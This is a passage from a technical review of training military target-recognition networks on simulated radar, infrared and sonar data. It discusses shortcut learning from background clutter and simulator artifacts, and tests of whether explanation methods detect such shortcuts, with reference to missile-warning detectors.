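Ground brightness had a similar effect. With the shifts in place, raising the simulated ground from a very dark level to one near the real average improved accuracy from 25.5 to 43.1 per cent. The ground was the same for all ten vehicles, so it could not identify any of them, and the problem looks more like missing variation than a shortcut. Randomising the brightness along with the resolution, the noise and the vehicle's brightest points raised accuracy to 50.5 per cent. Adversarial training, which disturbs the training images to make them harder, raised it to 66.7 per cent, and a larger network and averaging brought it to 75.3 per cent.

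Kim and colleagues, who randomised the ground in SAMPLE, got a bigger improvement on an easier test. With randomisation, their standard network's accuracy on measured images rose from 52.5 to 94.7 per cent, and all eight networks they tried scored above 87 per cent. The test images kept SAMPLE's close match and alignment with the simulated ones, so these scores probably overstate how well the method works. In a second experiment, they placed the measured vehicles on other real backgrounds. The network trained without randomised ground scored higher there, at 79.7 per cent, even though the backgrounds were new. For that experiment it had trained on 1,345 images instead of 806, and on the same viewing angles as the test. A large part of its shortfall in the first experiment may therefore have come from too few training images and angles rather than from anything misleading about the ground.

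Some of the loss also comes from differences between versions of the same vehicle rather than from simulation. Camus and colleagues trained a network on real MSTAR images that included only one version of the T72. It identified 93.4 per cent of new images of that version and 71.6 per cent of images of other versions. For the BMP2, accuracy fell from 80.5 to 67.7 per cent. Networks trained only on simulated MOCEM images did better than this network did on the unfamiliar versions, scoring 77.2 per cent on the T72 and 80.2 per cent on the BMP2. The comparison favours simulation somewhat, because the team used an older training method for the real images. Still, it shows that a network trained on simulated tanks may fail on a real one because the version differs, so a developer should not assume that the simulator is at fault.

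### Ships, and the photographs that helped

Infrared sensors are closer to missile warning, and the most impressive result with them comes from a study of ships. In *Deep Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2020), Westlake, Volonakis and colleagues had no real infrared images for training, so they generated 972,000 simulated ones, showing ten classes of ship at distances of one to ten kilometres. They used these to train a standard object detector. On a real infrared video, its precision peaked at 99.1 per cent and its recall at 93.2 per cent.

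This is evidence against the view that detectors trained in simulation must fail on real sensors, but it is weaker than it sounds. As well as simulated images, the successful detector had trained on 8,343 ordinary photographs of the same classes of ship, which the team had collected online and altered to look more like infrared. The team scored each version by its F-score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

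| Training images | Best F-score on the real video |
|---|---|
| Simulated infrared only | 0.42 |
| Simulated infrared and ordinary photographs | 0.50 |
| Simulated infrared and altered photographs | 0.96 |

On its simulated training images, the detector had precision above 0.98 and recall above 0.92, which implies an F-score of about 0.95. The gap in F-score between simulated images and real measurements was therefore more than 0.5 when the detector was trained on simulation alone.

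One possible cause is how the team built the images. The simulator drew each ship against a plain sea and sky, which the team then covered with real photographs of waves, clouds and coastlines to add variety, leaving the ship's pixels untouched. The ship was often the only fully computer-drawn thing in the picture, so a detector could find it by looking for smooth, artificial surfaces. That rule would have been less useful on the added photographs of ships, where ships and surroundings had equally natural textures. Nobody has tested this explanation. The simulated ships also had randomly chosen, possibly unrealistic surface temperatures, and there were only ten hulls.

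The improvement from 0.50 to 0.96 came from randomly transforming only the brightness of the photographs' pixels. The ships were the same both times, so the detector evidently required examples with the right range of brightness patterns as well as the right shapes.

The test used only one video of one frigate, and the reported scores are the best the detector reached on that video during training. Westlake's doctoral thesis, *The Application of Deep Learning Algorithms to Longwave Infrared Missile Seekers* (2021), reports an F-score of 0.945 on a cluttered real sequence, so the success was not due to a single lucky run. The thesis does not establish how well the detector would work with other ships, weather or cameras.

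Mixing real and simulated material within an image is a common compromise. In *Real-data performance evaluation of composite synthetic IR data*, Spell, Nadell and colleagues (2023) trained networks on infrared composites of this kind and tested them on real infrared images. They report a notable improvement over earlier synthetic approaches, and found that the range of object sizes in the training images, measured in pixels, made an important difference. Developers set object size by choosing how far away to place the objects, so it is a scenario convention.

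### Drones and a hundred real images

Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) found a less favourable result for simulation in a more recent infrared study, *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*. They made 20,000 simulated thermal images of drones, trained detectors on either these or 100 real images, and tested them on 3,000 other real images. Two of the three families of detector did worse when trained on the simulated images. The third did better with simulated images, but only because it learned almost nothing from so few real ones. Some of the real training and test images came from the same public collection, which may have helped the detectors trained on real images.

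Every detector did better when trained first on the simulated images and then on the 100 real ones than when trained on the real images alone. The networks had clearly learned something useful about drones from the simulated images.

Liiv and colleagues also measured how the simulated and real images differed. Sharp changes in brightness within the drone were over four times as strong in real images, because motors and batteries heat a real drone unevenly. The team gave the simulated drones a nearly uniform glow of random strength, which it increased against dark backgrounds to keep them visible. A detector trained on these images could learn to look for a smooth object that always stands out, but real drones are uneven and sometimes hard to see. The team did not test whether its detectors had learned that rule, and the wrong heat pattern could also have hurt a detector that relied on the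 drone's true signature.

Adding nearly 20,000 ordinary colour photographs of birds to the simulated images improved detection in all three families, even though, by the team's measure, the photographs made the training data less like real thermal images. The test images contained no birds, so the improvement did not come from learning to reject birds. The team thinks the birds' shapes taught the detectors more about small flying objects. But the photographs were also real images, like the ship photographs in the 2020 study, so they may have made it harder for the detectors to rely on features found only in simulated images.

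### Altering a simulated vehicle to fix an error

Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, came closer to tracing particular errors to particular features of simulated images. Using real mid-wave infrared video of eight kinds of vehicle, they trained a detector on front and back views and tested it on side views. The detector scored 90.0 per cent when trained on real images alone and 94.6 per cent when they added simulated side views.

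The simulated images also introduced new mistakes. The detector confused a civilian SUV with a BTR70 troop carrier 57 times. The team estimated how much each patch of an image contributed to the detector's decisions, and found that it relied mainly on the SUV's hot bonnet, which from some angles appears where the BTR70 has its hot exhaust. It relied less on the SUV's sides and rear, which were too glossy in the simulated images and had reflections that the real SUV lacked. When the team made these surfaces duller, the confusions fell to 24 and the overall score rose to 95.7 per cent.

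The glossy surface was a regular feature of the rendered images, and removing it reduced a specific error on real images. This is unusually direct evidence that the gloss contributed to the error. The gloss seems to have hidden a useful feature, so the detector used a less reliable one, which is not quite the same as relying on the gloss itself.

The team's other change made the simulation less realistic. The detector was confusing the hot engine of the ZSU23-4, an anti-aircraft vehicle, with the BTR70's exhaust, so the team darkened the engine in the simulated images. This also raised the score to 95.7 per cent, and both changes together gave 96.1 per cent. A physically correct heat source can still be a poor cue, and judging the simulated images only by their realism would have ruled out this change.

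Mital and colleagues chose their changes after studying errors on the test images, so the 1.5-point gain is probably an overestimate. They also trained on real images throughout, so the study is evidence about repairing a mixed training set and cannot be used to predict how a detector trained only on simulation would perform.

### Why a few real images help so much

A few real images can close much of the gap left by training on simulation. In *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning*, Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on simulated colour images of 15 types of military vehicle. It scored 0.338 out of 1 on real photographs. Adding two real photographs of each type, 30 in all, to the training data raised the score to 0.559.

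Thirty photographs cannot cover much of the variety in the real world, so they may have mainly taught the network to ignore artifacts. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, offers this as a possible explanation but leaves the question open. A handful of real images could equally correct for an inaccurate model of the sensor, or for simulated targets whose appearance is distributed differently from that of real ones.

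One of Heslinga and colleagues' networks, trained on both simulated and real images, scored 0.762 on real photographs, even though the two kinds of image still formed clearly separate groups inside the network. A network can represent the difference between simulated and real images without basing its decisions on it, so this separation alone does not show that the network relies on that difference.

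They also describe a sonar experiment that combined simulated targets with real backgrounds, which is a risky design. The network trained on about 1,000 simulated views of two dummy munitions, of the kind found on the seabed, and on 500 real recordings of clutter. If it had only learned to tell simulated data from real, it would have missed the munitions in the real test recordings.

When the researchers gave the network the sonar data as ordinary images, it did almost as well on real munitions as on simulated ones. When they converted the same data into charts of how each object responded to different sound frequencies, it did much worse on the real ones. The first result shows that the risky design does not always produce a shortcut. The second could mean that the charts contained a more obvious trace of the simulator, or that the simulator modeled the objects' resonances incorrectly. The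 charts were also noisier. The test included only 87 real images of munitions, but it illustrates that the size of a gap depends on how developers present the data.

### From ships to points of light

The ships and vehicles in these experiments were resolved targets, meaning they covered enough pixels to show a shape. A simulator can get a shape roughly right from a good three-dimensional model. A distant missile, however, is a point-source target, and its brightness pattern depends on the physics of a burning plume. None of the infrared studies above tested whether a simulator can reproduce such a pattern well enough to train a detector.

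Resolved targets also give a network more real evidence, which can keep detection high when an artifact disappears. In the earlier two-cue example, a target raised the signature measure by 2 and the artifact measure by 3, and losing the artifact cut detection from 96.4 to 24.4 per cent. If the signature were instead as clear as that of a large ship at close range and raised its measure by 6, the best rule would be 6x + 3y, with a threshold of 22.5. Real targets without the artifact would average 36, about two standard deviations above the threshold, so detection would fall only from 99.96 to 97.8 per cent. This detector would still give weight to the artifact, but a test on real ships would barely reveal it. A good result on a large, clear target is therefore weak evidence that a detector for faint points of light would also transfer.

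The radar experiments also differ from missile warning in what the network has to decide. Every MSTAR image contains a vehicle, and the network only has to identify which type it is. An artifact that the simulator leaves on every target doesn't help it tell them apart. In missile warning, the main decision is whether a target is present at all, so the same artifact would be a perfect cue. The ship and drone detectors faced a version of this problem, and they had large performance gaps when trained only on simulation.

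A simulated missile that covers only a few pixels cannot show the glossy panels or overly smooth surfaces that troubled the ship and drone studies, but it can still have the wrong blur or fluctuate too little. Small targets are also difficult even between real settings. *Rethinking Generalizable Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports that differences between sensors, viewing conditions and targets limit how well detectors for small infrared targets transfer from one real setting to another. If a missile detector fails after moving from a simulator to a satellite, the cause could be these differences, a simulator artifact, or both.

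## Experiments that remove the target from the image

One way to test whether a network relies on the wrong cue is to hide the target and check whether the network can still identify it. This is more direct than measuring a drop in accuracy on real data, which does not show which cue the network used. In this background-only control, any accuracy above chance must come from something other than the target, or from traces of the target that the mask failed to cover. Radar researchers have run this test on images of military vehicles for about twenty years, and their results are the most direct public evidence that military recognition models can use the wrong cue.

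### Ten vehicles and the grass around them

Most of these experiments use MSTAR, the real radar images on which Camus and colleagues tested networks trained in simulation. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory collected the images between 1995 and 1997. In the standard trial, researchers train a network on images taken with the radar 17 degrees below the horizontal and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Deep networks now identify about 99 per cent of the test images correctly.

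Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* that MSTAR's images of one type of vehicle often share the same background. A parked vehicle stays on the same patch of ground while the aircraft flies around it, and a two-degree change in angle barely alters how that patch looks. The ground was all flat grassland, but grass reflects radar differently depending on how tall, sparse and wet it is, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*. The clutter around each type of vehicle therefore had its own brightness and texture, which were similar in the training and test images. The details of the collection are not public, so outsiders cannot work out exactly how this happened.

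Brightness alone can be a strong cue. *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that in some widely used copies of the images, the ground around the BRDM2 scout car was much brighter than the ground around the 2S1 howitzer. A network trained on these copies scored 97.2 per cent, but only 65.3 per cent when the researchers evened out the contrast of the test images. Some of that drop may have come from testing the network on images processed in an unfamiliar way. A network trained on evened-out images scored 88.5 per cent, which is a fairer estimate of accuracy without the brightness cue.

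*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) traces the problem to Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004 and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005, who showed that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting clutter that was identical in the training and test images. They warned against assuming similar results in real conditions. In 2018 Zhou and colleagues trained a network on MSTAR clutter alone, and it identified over 40 per cent of the vehicles, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020), a survey of methods tested on MSTAR, listed the background as one of the data set's major flaws. More than half of the studies in the field still use MSTAR, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

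### A black square over the vehicle

Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built ATRNet-STAR, a much larger data set, to replace MSTAR, which they criticised for its "pseudo-correlation between target and background". They used a drone-mounted radar to record 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes: a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil.

Shaya tested both data sets. The main experiments used ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image network already trained on ordinary photographs. Shaya centred a square on each vehicle and trained separate networks on four kinds of input:

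- the full image
- the background only, with every pixel inside the square set to zero
- the vehicle only, with every pixel outside the square set to zero
- the position of the mask only, as a map of which pixels the square hides, with no radar data at all.

Each network received the same kind of input in training and testing. Shaya trained each one three times with different random seeds (the numbers that set its random choices) and averaged the results. Within each experiment, the square was the same size for every vehicle, so the network could not use its size to identify the vehicle. Shaya also adjusted each image's contrast using only the visible pixels, because a bright vehicle could otherwise have altered the background even while hidden.

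| Data set | Full image | Background only | Vehicle only | Mask position only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | Not applicable | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

The MSTAR images are 128 pixels wide, and the square in the background-only test was 96 pixels wide, so the network received only a border 16 pixels deep. A 64-pixel square, which leaves three-quarters of the image visible, gave almost the same accuracy, 74.9 per cent. The useful information was therefore spread across the ground, not just beside the vehicle. A small network that Shaya trained from scratch still scored 39.9 per cent with a border only 8 pixels deep.

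The mask-position test checks whether the position of the masking square helps a network identify the vehicle. In MSTAR every vehicle is at the centre, so the square never moves. In ATRNet-STAR the vehicles are off-centre and the square moves with them, so a network could score well if certain types tended to appear in certain parts of the image. The network scored 5.2 per cent in this test, about twice the chance level, so position explains very little of the 63.3 per cent.

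A square can also fail to cover everything the vehicle contributes to the image. With the radar at 15 degrees, a vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a radar shadow about nine metres long, which could extend beyond the square. In ATRNet-STAR the square was 80 pixels wide, or roughly ten metres, so the ends of a long bus or lorry might have been visible. Some of the background-only accuracy could therefore come from the vehicle's real signature.

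Most of it more likely comes from how the ATRNet-STAR team collected and divided its images. Liu and colleagues seldom moved the vehicles between recordings because of the time and cost. They then randomly assigned 70 per cent of the images to training and 30 per cent to testing. The radar recorded each view in four polarisations, which are combinations of the orientations of the transmitted and received waves. As a result, a test image could show the same vehicle on the same ground from the same angle as a training image, and the network could identify the vehicle by recognising the ground. Simulated clips that reuse flight paths have the same weakness.

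### Moving the vehicles to new scenes

ATRNet-STAR also has a harder official test, in which a network trains on the two open scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and is tested on the city, factory and woodland. Shaya repeated the four experiments on this test. The table's figures for the training scenes come from images Shaya kept out of training.

| Input | Training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
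| Full image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Mask position only | 6.9% | 5.2% |

On new scenes, the network scored 8 points higher without the background than with it, and it improved in all three scenes. A network that ignored the background would have scored as well with it as without it, so the lower score on full images suggests that the network had learned to use the background and that unfamiliar backgrounds then caused errors.

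The background-only results also suggest that any parts of the vehicle visible outside the square did not provide much of the 75.6 per cent accuracy. Those parts should have remained somewhat useful in the new scenes, as the vehicle itself did, but accuracy fell to 6.9 per cent, close to what the position of the mask gives. This is not conclusive, because buildings and trees also change a vehicle's shadow.

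The network must have used much finer details of the ground than the type of scene. Distinguishing soil from sandstone does narrow the choice, because only 11 of the 40 vehicle types appear on bare soil. But a network using only the type of scene could classify at most about 4 per cent of the training-scene images correctly.

The background accounts for only part of the failure. Even with vehicle-only images, accuracy fell by 64 points between the training scenes and the new ones. Liu and colleagues note that buildings can block the radar's view of a vehicle and that reflections from nearby trees can overlap it. The vehicle-only images also kept some of the misleading background. The box around a typical vehicle is 45 pixels wide and fills about a third of the 80-pixel square, and most of the rest is ground and shadow. The 8-point difference may therefore understate the harm the background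 did.

The best official result on this test among networks that use ordinary radar images is 33.6 per cent. The network that achieved it also learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings, which fits Shaya's finding, although the networks differ in other ways too.

### A model pretrained on radar images

Shaya tested whether a model with more radar training would rely more on the vehicle than ConvNeXt, which was trained on photographs before radar images. The test used SARATR-X, a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data that others can adapt to their own tasks. Its developers had trained it on about 180,000 radar images by hiding parts of each one and having the model fill them in.

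| Data set and input | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, full image | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MSTAR, background only | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, full image | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR, background only | 67.5% | 63.3% |

The two networks were almost equally accurate on full images, but SARATR-X scored 4 to 6 points higher with every seed when the vehicle was hidden. Shaya suggests that filling in missing parts of radar images may have taught SARATR-X to represent terrain texture well, but did not test this.

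Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background, but the experiment shows only that it can extract more information from the background when the image contains nothing else. On the new scenes, removing the background raised SARATR-X's accuracy by 9.3 points, from 16.8 to 26.1 per cent, and ConvNeXt's by 8 points. SARATR-X may therefore have depended slightly more on the background in full images, but the difference is too small to be sure of with three seeds.

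The comparison covers one foundation model and one way of adapting it. Shaya is the paper's only author, though the code is public. The MSTAR result agrees with many earlier studies, but the results on ATRNet-STAR and the foundation model are new and would benefit from independent replication.

### Whether a network uses the cue

Shaya trained one network on MSTAR backgrounds and another on full images. The background network's score of 73.3 per cent shows that the background contains a usable cue, but not how much a network uses that cue when the vehicle is also visible. It therefore does not mean that about three-quarters of a normal network's performance comes from the background. The vehicle-only network scored 98.5 per cent, so a network could ignore the background almost completely and still come close to the full-image network's 99.1 per cent.

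In the two-cue example from earlier, a rule that uses only the artifact is right 93.3 per cent of the time, whether the missile's signature is faint or clear. But when the artifact disappears, the combined rule misses most faint targets and very few clear ones. Two detectors with the same result on a background-only control could therefore miss very different shares of targets once the artifact is gone.

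To measure how much a network uses the background, researchers have to train it on full images and then change the background. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, used a network that identified 98 per cent of complete MSTAR images. They blacked out different regions of the test images without retraining the network. Accuracy fell to 27 per cent with the vehicle hidden and almost as far, to 33 per cent, with the background clutter hidden.

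The effect of hiding the clutter varied greatly between vehicles. Accuracy on the BTR70 troop carrier fell from 100 to 5 per cent, but the network still identified 99 per cent of the ZSU anti-aircraft guns.

A vehicle surrounded by solid black looks unlike anything in the training data, which could confuse even a network that normally ignores the background. The network labelled 97 per cent of ZIL trucks correctly when only the clutter around them was visible. This could mean that it relies heavily on the background, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that it may choose "ZIL" when it is unsure. They also point out that radar waves bouncing between the vehicle and the ground can appear in the area around the vehicle, so the clutter may contain some real information about the target.

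Peng and colleagues avoided the black surroundings by keeping the vehicle and its shadow in each test image and replacing the clutter with real clutter that the same radar had recorded elsewhere. Six networks that had scored between 96 and 98 per cent on the original images lost between 48 and 73 points. All six lost more when the background was black, which suggests that black masks exaggerate the effect. Making the original clutter just 3 decibels stronger, which raises its pixel values by about 40 per cent, was enough to lower scores by between 35 and 73 points.

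The team next retrained the networks on images whose clutter they had replaced with black or random noise, and penalised any change this caused in the networks' internal features. The retrained networks lost less than 5 points on the same real replacement clutter, and at most 1.3 points of their original accuracy. The vehicles were therefore still recognisable after being cut out and pasted onto new ground, so damage to their signatures is unlikely to explain why the ordinary networks failed to recognise them.

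This is much stronger evidence of reliance on the background than the 73.3 per cent figure. Li and colleagues also used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction between parts of an image, and found that clutter contributed substantially.

### From parked vehicles to simulated missiles

All the images in these experiments are real. The link between vehicle and ground came from where people parked the vehicles and how they divided the images, not from a simulator. The experiments show that recognition networks can learn a misleading cue and still score about 99 per cent on a standard test. They do not show that a network has learned such a cue from a missile simulator, and the percentages cannot be used to estimate how often that happens.

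The closest equivalent in simulated data is a convention for building scenarios, such as placing launches over one set of backgrounds and harmless events over another. A classifier can then learn the backgrounds, as the radar networks did. The cue could be more reliable than in MSTAR because a simulator can repeat a background exactly, while two real recordings of a field always differ slightly.

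A simulator also makes this problem much easier to fix. A developer can generate the same background with and without a missile, or place every type of missile over every background. Doing the same with real vehicles would mean moving each one to many sites and flying over it again. Recording the ATRNet-STAR images took eight people six months, even though it involved few such moves.

Shaya also deliberately created a convention in an experiment on radar angle. In one version, all 40 vehicle types had training images taken at 15 degrees and none at 60. The network correctly identified the vehicle in 22.4 per cent of images taken at 60 degrees. In another version, 30 of the types also had training images at 60 degrees. Accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0 per cent, although each had as many training images as before. The network assigned 89.5 per cent of their images to one of the 30 types,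 where random guessing would have assigned 75 per cent. It had apparently learned that an image taken at 60 degrees must show one of the types that had training images at that angle.

The effect depended on the size of the gap. Between 30 and 45 degrees, accuracy on the missing types fell only from 71.0 to 68.6 per cent. Still, a developer of missile detectors could easily create a similar pattern by using training data that show well-known missiles in all weather but a new missile only under clear skies. A classifier that identifies missile types might then label the new missile as a familiar type whenever there is cloud. Adding more cloudy clips of the familiar missiles could make this worse.

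Every radar image contained a vehicle, so every image received a square mask. The background-only control needs changes for missile detection because some clips contain no target. If a developer masks only the clips with a launch, a model can identify those clips by the mask. The clips without a launch need masks of the same size that move in the same way, and a mask-position test can check whether the two sets of masks still differ.

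The control also cannot detect artifacts in the target's own pixels, because the mask hides them. A simulated plume that has the wrong blur or fluctuates too little would leave background-only accuracy at chance. A zero-signature control, which keeps the injection process but sets the target's brightness to zero, can detect some of the traces that a mask would hide.

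## Experiments on whether explanation methods reveal shortcuts

Masking a vehicle or swapping its background tests a cue that the researcher already suspects. Explanation methods might also reveal unsuspected cues, because they estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a trained network's decision. Lewis, Scarnati and Parke (2020) applied such methods to networks trained on simulated radar images, reasoning that this should show whether a network uses relevant information such as the target's shape.

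### Heat maps and Shapley values

A heat map colours each part of an image by how much it mattered to the network's output. The simplest kind, a saliency map, shows how much a slight change to each pixel would change the network's score for a category.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works on a coarser scale. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of small grids, each showing where one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score changes with each value in a grid and averages the results to get the grid's weight. It then adds the weighted grids together, sets negative totals to zero, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. With two grids weighted 0.8 and 0.1, a cell with values 5 and 2 gets a heat of 4.2, and a cell with values 0 and 6 gets 0.6.

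Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For an image, the players are regions, and the method reveals them one at a time, records how much each one adds, and averages over every possible order. Belloni and colleagues blacked out parts of MSTAR images and published the accuracy for every combination of target, shadow and clutter, which is enough for a worked example. The example assumes that accuracy on a completely black image is no better than guessing.

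| Visible regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 10% (assumed) |
| Target | 34% |
| Shadow | 16% |
| Clutter | 23% |
| Target and shadow | 33% |
| Target and clutter | 65% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| All three | 98% |

The three regions can be added in six orders. Clutter comes first in two and adds 13 points each time. It adds 31 points when it follows the target alone, 11 when it follows the shadow alone, and 65 in each of the two orders where it comes last. Its average over the six orders is 33 points. The same calculation gives 41.5 points for the target and 13.5 for the shadow. The three values add up to 88 points, the full rise from 10 to 98 per cent, so clutter gets 37.5 per cent of the credit.

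Most of that credit comes from combinations, since no region does well by itself. The calculation also inherits any distortion from the black masks.

### Clutter's share of the credit

Li and colleagues calculated Shapley values for eight networks trained on MSTAR, using the score each network gave the correct vehicle rather than the network's accuracy. They hid image regions by replacing them with faint random noise. Clutter received 27 to 50 per cent of the credit, and more than the target did in four of the eight networks. The networks with the smallest and largest clutter shares scored 97.2 and 98.2 per cent on the test images, so accuracy did not reveal the difference.

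In one network, the target's contribution was negative for the four vehicles that stood out least from the ground, meaning that replacing the target with noise would have raised their scores.

Grad-CAM studies of the same data disagree. Shaya describes an earlier study by Heiligers and Huizing, whose network was 97.6 per cent accurate and relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles. Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022), in *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP*, concluded that their network used only target information, not clutter. LIME and SHAP are two other methods of assigning credit to input features, and SHAP is based on Shapley values.

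Both findings could be right, because different networks can learn different rules from the same images. But all six of Peng and colleagues' ordinary networks did much worse on new clutter, so a network that ignored clutter completely would be unusual. Replacing the clutter in Panati and colleagues' test images would be a more convincing check than a third kind of heat map.

### Cues the investigator does not suspect

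Nobody knows exactly how much any MSTAR network relies on clutter, so these studies cannot show whether the explanations are correct. Other researchers have therefore planted a shortcut themselves, confirmed that a network uses it, and checked whether explanation methods expose it.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three cues in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The cues were a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, and each was given to only one category of images. To test whether a network relied on a cue, they added it to images that the network had put in other categories. They classified the network as flawed if more than 85 per cent of those images switched to the cue's category, and as sound if fewer than 10 per cent did.

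When a test image contained the tag, the heat maps usually highlighted it. For networks that relied on the tag to judge bone age from hand X-rays, four methods produced maps with a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map showing only the tag, where 1 means identical. However, similarities were also 0.46 to 0.61 for hand X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 for dog images when the networks ignored the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it.

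All the heat-map methods struggled with the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there. Blur is the planted cue most like a simulator artifact, because it is a property of the pixels rather than a distinct object.

An investigator who does not know about a cue may also examine only images that lack it. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of flawed and sound networks on clean images, and concluded that the maps gave no useful warning of the tag or stripes. But for three of the four methods, the similarity on hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's own scale, so the maps did differ. Even so, a developer with one suspect network usually has no sound version to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued in response that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, but it too compares flawed networks with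 sound ones.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team warned only some of them that the classifier might rely on a false cue. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation provided | Sound network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, warning |
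|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heat maps made people a little more cautious about the flawed network, but not cautious enough to reject it. The only group that rejected it had both a warning and a method that measures reliance on concepts the user names, such as the tag. That method requires the user to think of the concept first.

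### Watermarks, corner markers and spikes

Newer experiments have had mixed results. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) added a translucent watermark to 80 per cent of dog photographs and 20 per cent of cat photographs. A network trained on them scored 0.92 on similar images, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals, so it had clearly learned the shortcut. They trained other networks on photographs where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, or absent.

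Five heat-map methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whether the network had been trained with the watermark as a useful cue, with it as a harmless mark, or without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in that area's importance, while the watermark's role in training, as a useful cue or a harmless mark, explained only 2 to 3 per cent. The area's importance was highest for the networks trained without watermarks. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detecting filter, which involves no trained network.

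Clark and colleagues also planted a cue that was not confined to one part of the image, by darkening half the animal pictures and lightening half the vehicle pictures. The resulting network's score fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness was no longer correlated with the category. Four of the five methods gave brightness an importance that depended on how bright the test image was, and hardly at all on whether the network had learned to use brightness.

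Neither of these studies included Grad-CAM. It did well in a demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which put a white marker, five pixels square, in the top-left corner of every training picture of a car and no picture of a cat. On test images with the marker, the hottest point fell on that corner in 100 per cent of cases for Grad-CAM and 96 per cent for a saliency map. On images without it, the rates were 92 and 56 per cent.

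The 92 per cent is the most encouraging figure in these experiments, because a hot spot on an empty corner would puzzle an investigator who did not know about the marker. But this was an easy case, since the marker was always in the same place, matched the label perfectly, and was far from the object.

In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) planted a spike at the first time step of every training example in one of two categories. In one data set, this cut a network's accuracy on unaltered test data from 90 to 49 per cent. Their detection method calculates how strongly the network's error responds to each time step and averages this over all the examples in a category. It reports a shortcut if any one time step accounts for more than 15 per cent of the total.

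The test caught 19 of 24 networks with the planted spike (79 per cent) and raised no false alarms on 24 networks trained without it. The threshold may make this result look slightly better than it is, since the highest score among the networks without the spike was 0.146. The test needs neither real data nor a prior guess about which time step matters. It is suited to finding shortcuts that come from scenario conventions, such as ignition always occurring in the same frame of a clip.

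### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also examine a network's internal features, the numbers it calculates between the input and the answer. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on those numbers to test whether they contain particular information.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, used probes to look for traces of image compression that people can hardly see. They compressed photographs in 22 different ways and tied each category of object to one of them, with varying strictness. With no tie, a probe identified the compression at close to the chance rate. The stricter the tie, the better the probe did. Objects were recognised more accurately in test photographs with the same tie but, when the tie was strong, less accurately in the original ones.

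A successful probe shows only that a trace is present in the features. To measure whether the trace affected decisions, Stojnić and colleagues compared accuracy when a test photograph's compression matched that of reference photographs from the right category with accuracy when it matched that of photographs from the wrong ones. The difference also grew as the tie between category and compression strengthened. A missile developer could run both tests for noise or blur, but would have to choose which trace to probe for. A probe for one trace might still help reveal others, because tying categories to compression also made the features more informative about resizing and camera make.

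A probe on a single layer may miss part of a shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that no single block of layers accounted for the whole effect of a planted shortcut.

Other methods search a model's features without starting from a suspected shortcut. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many separate features, few of which are active at once. *BlueGlass* (2025) used one on an object detector and found a feature that responds strongly to hands, which suggested that the detector might sometimes use a hand as a shortcut.

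A feature found by a sparse autoencoder may not do what it appears to do. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Among the features that a standard measure counted as correctly recovered, 9 per cent in a well-trained autoencoder, and as many as 77 per cent in a degraded one, never became active when the true feature was present.

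*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search for features that a network relies on to identify a category but that rarely accompany that category in unbiased data. For missile detection, the unbiased data would have to include real launches.

### Explaining a point of light

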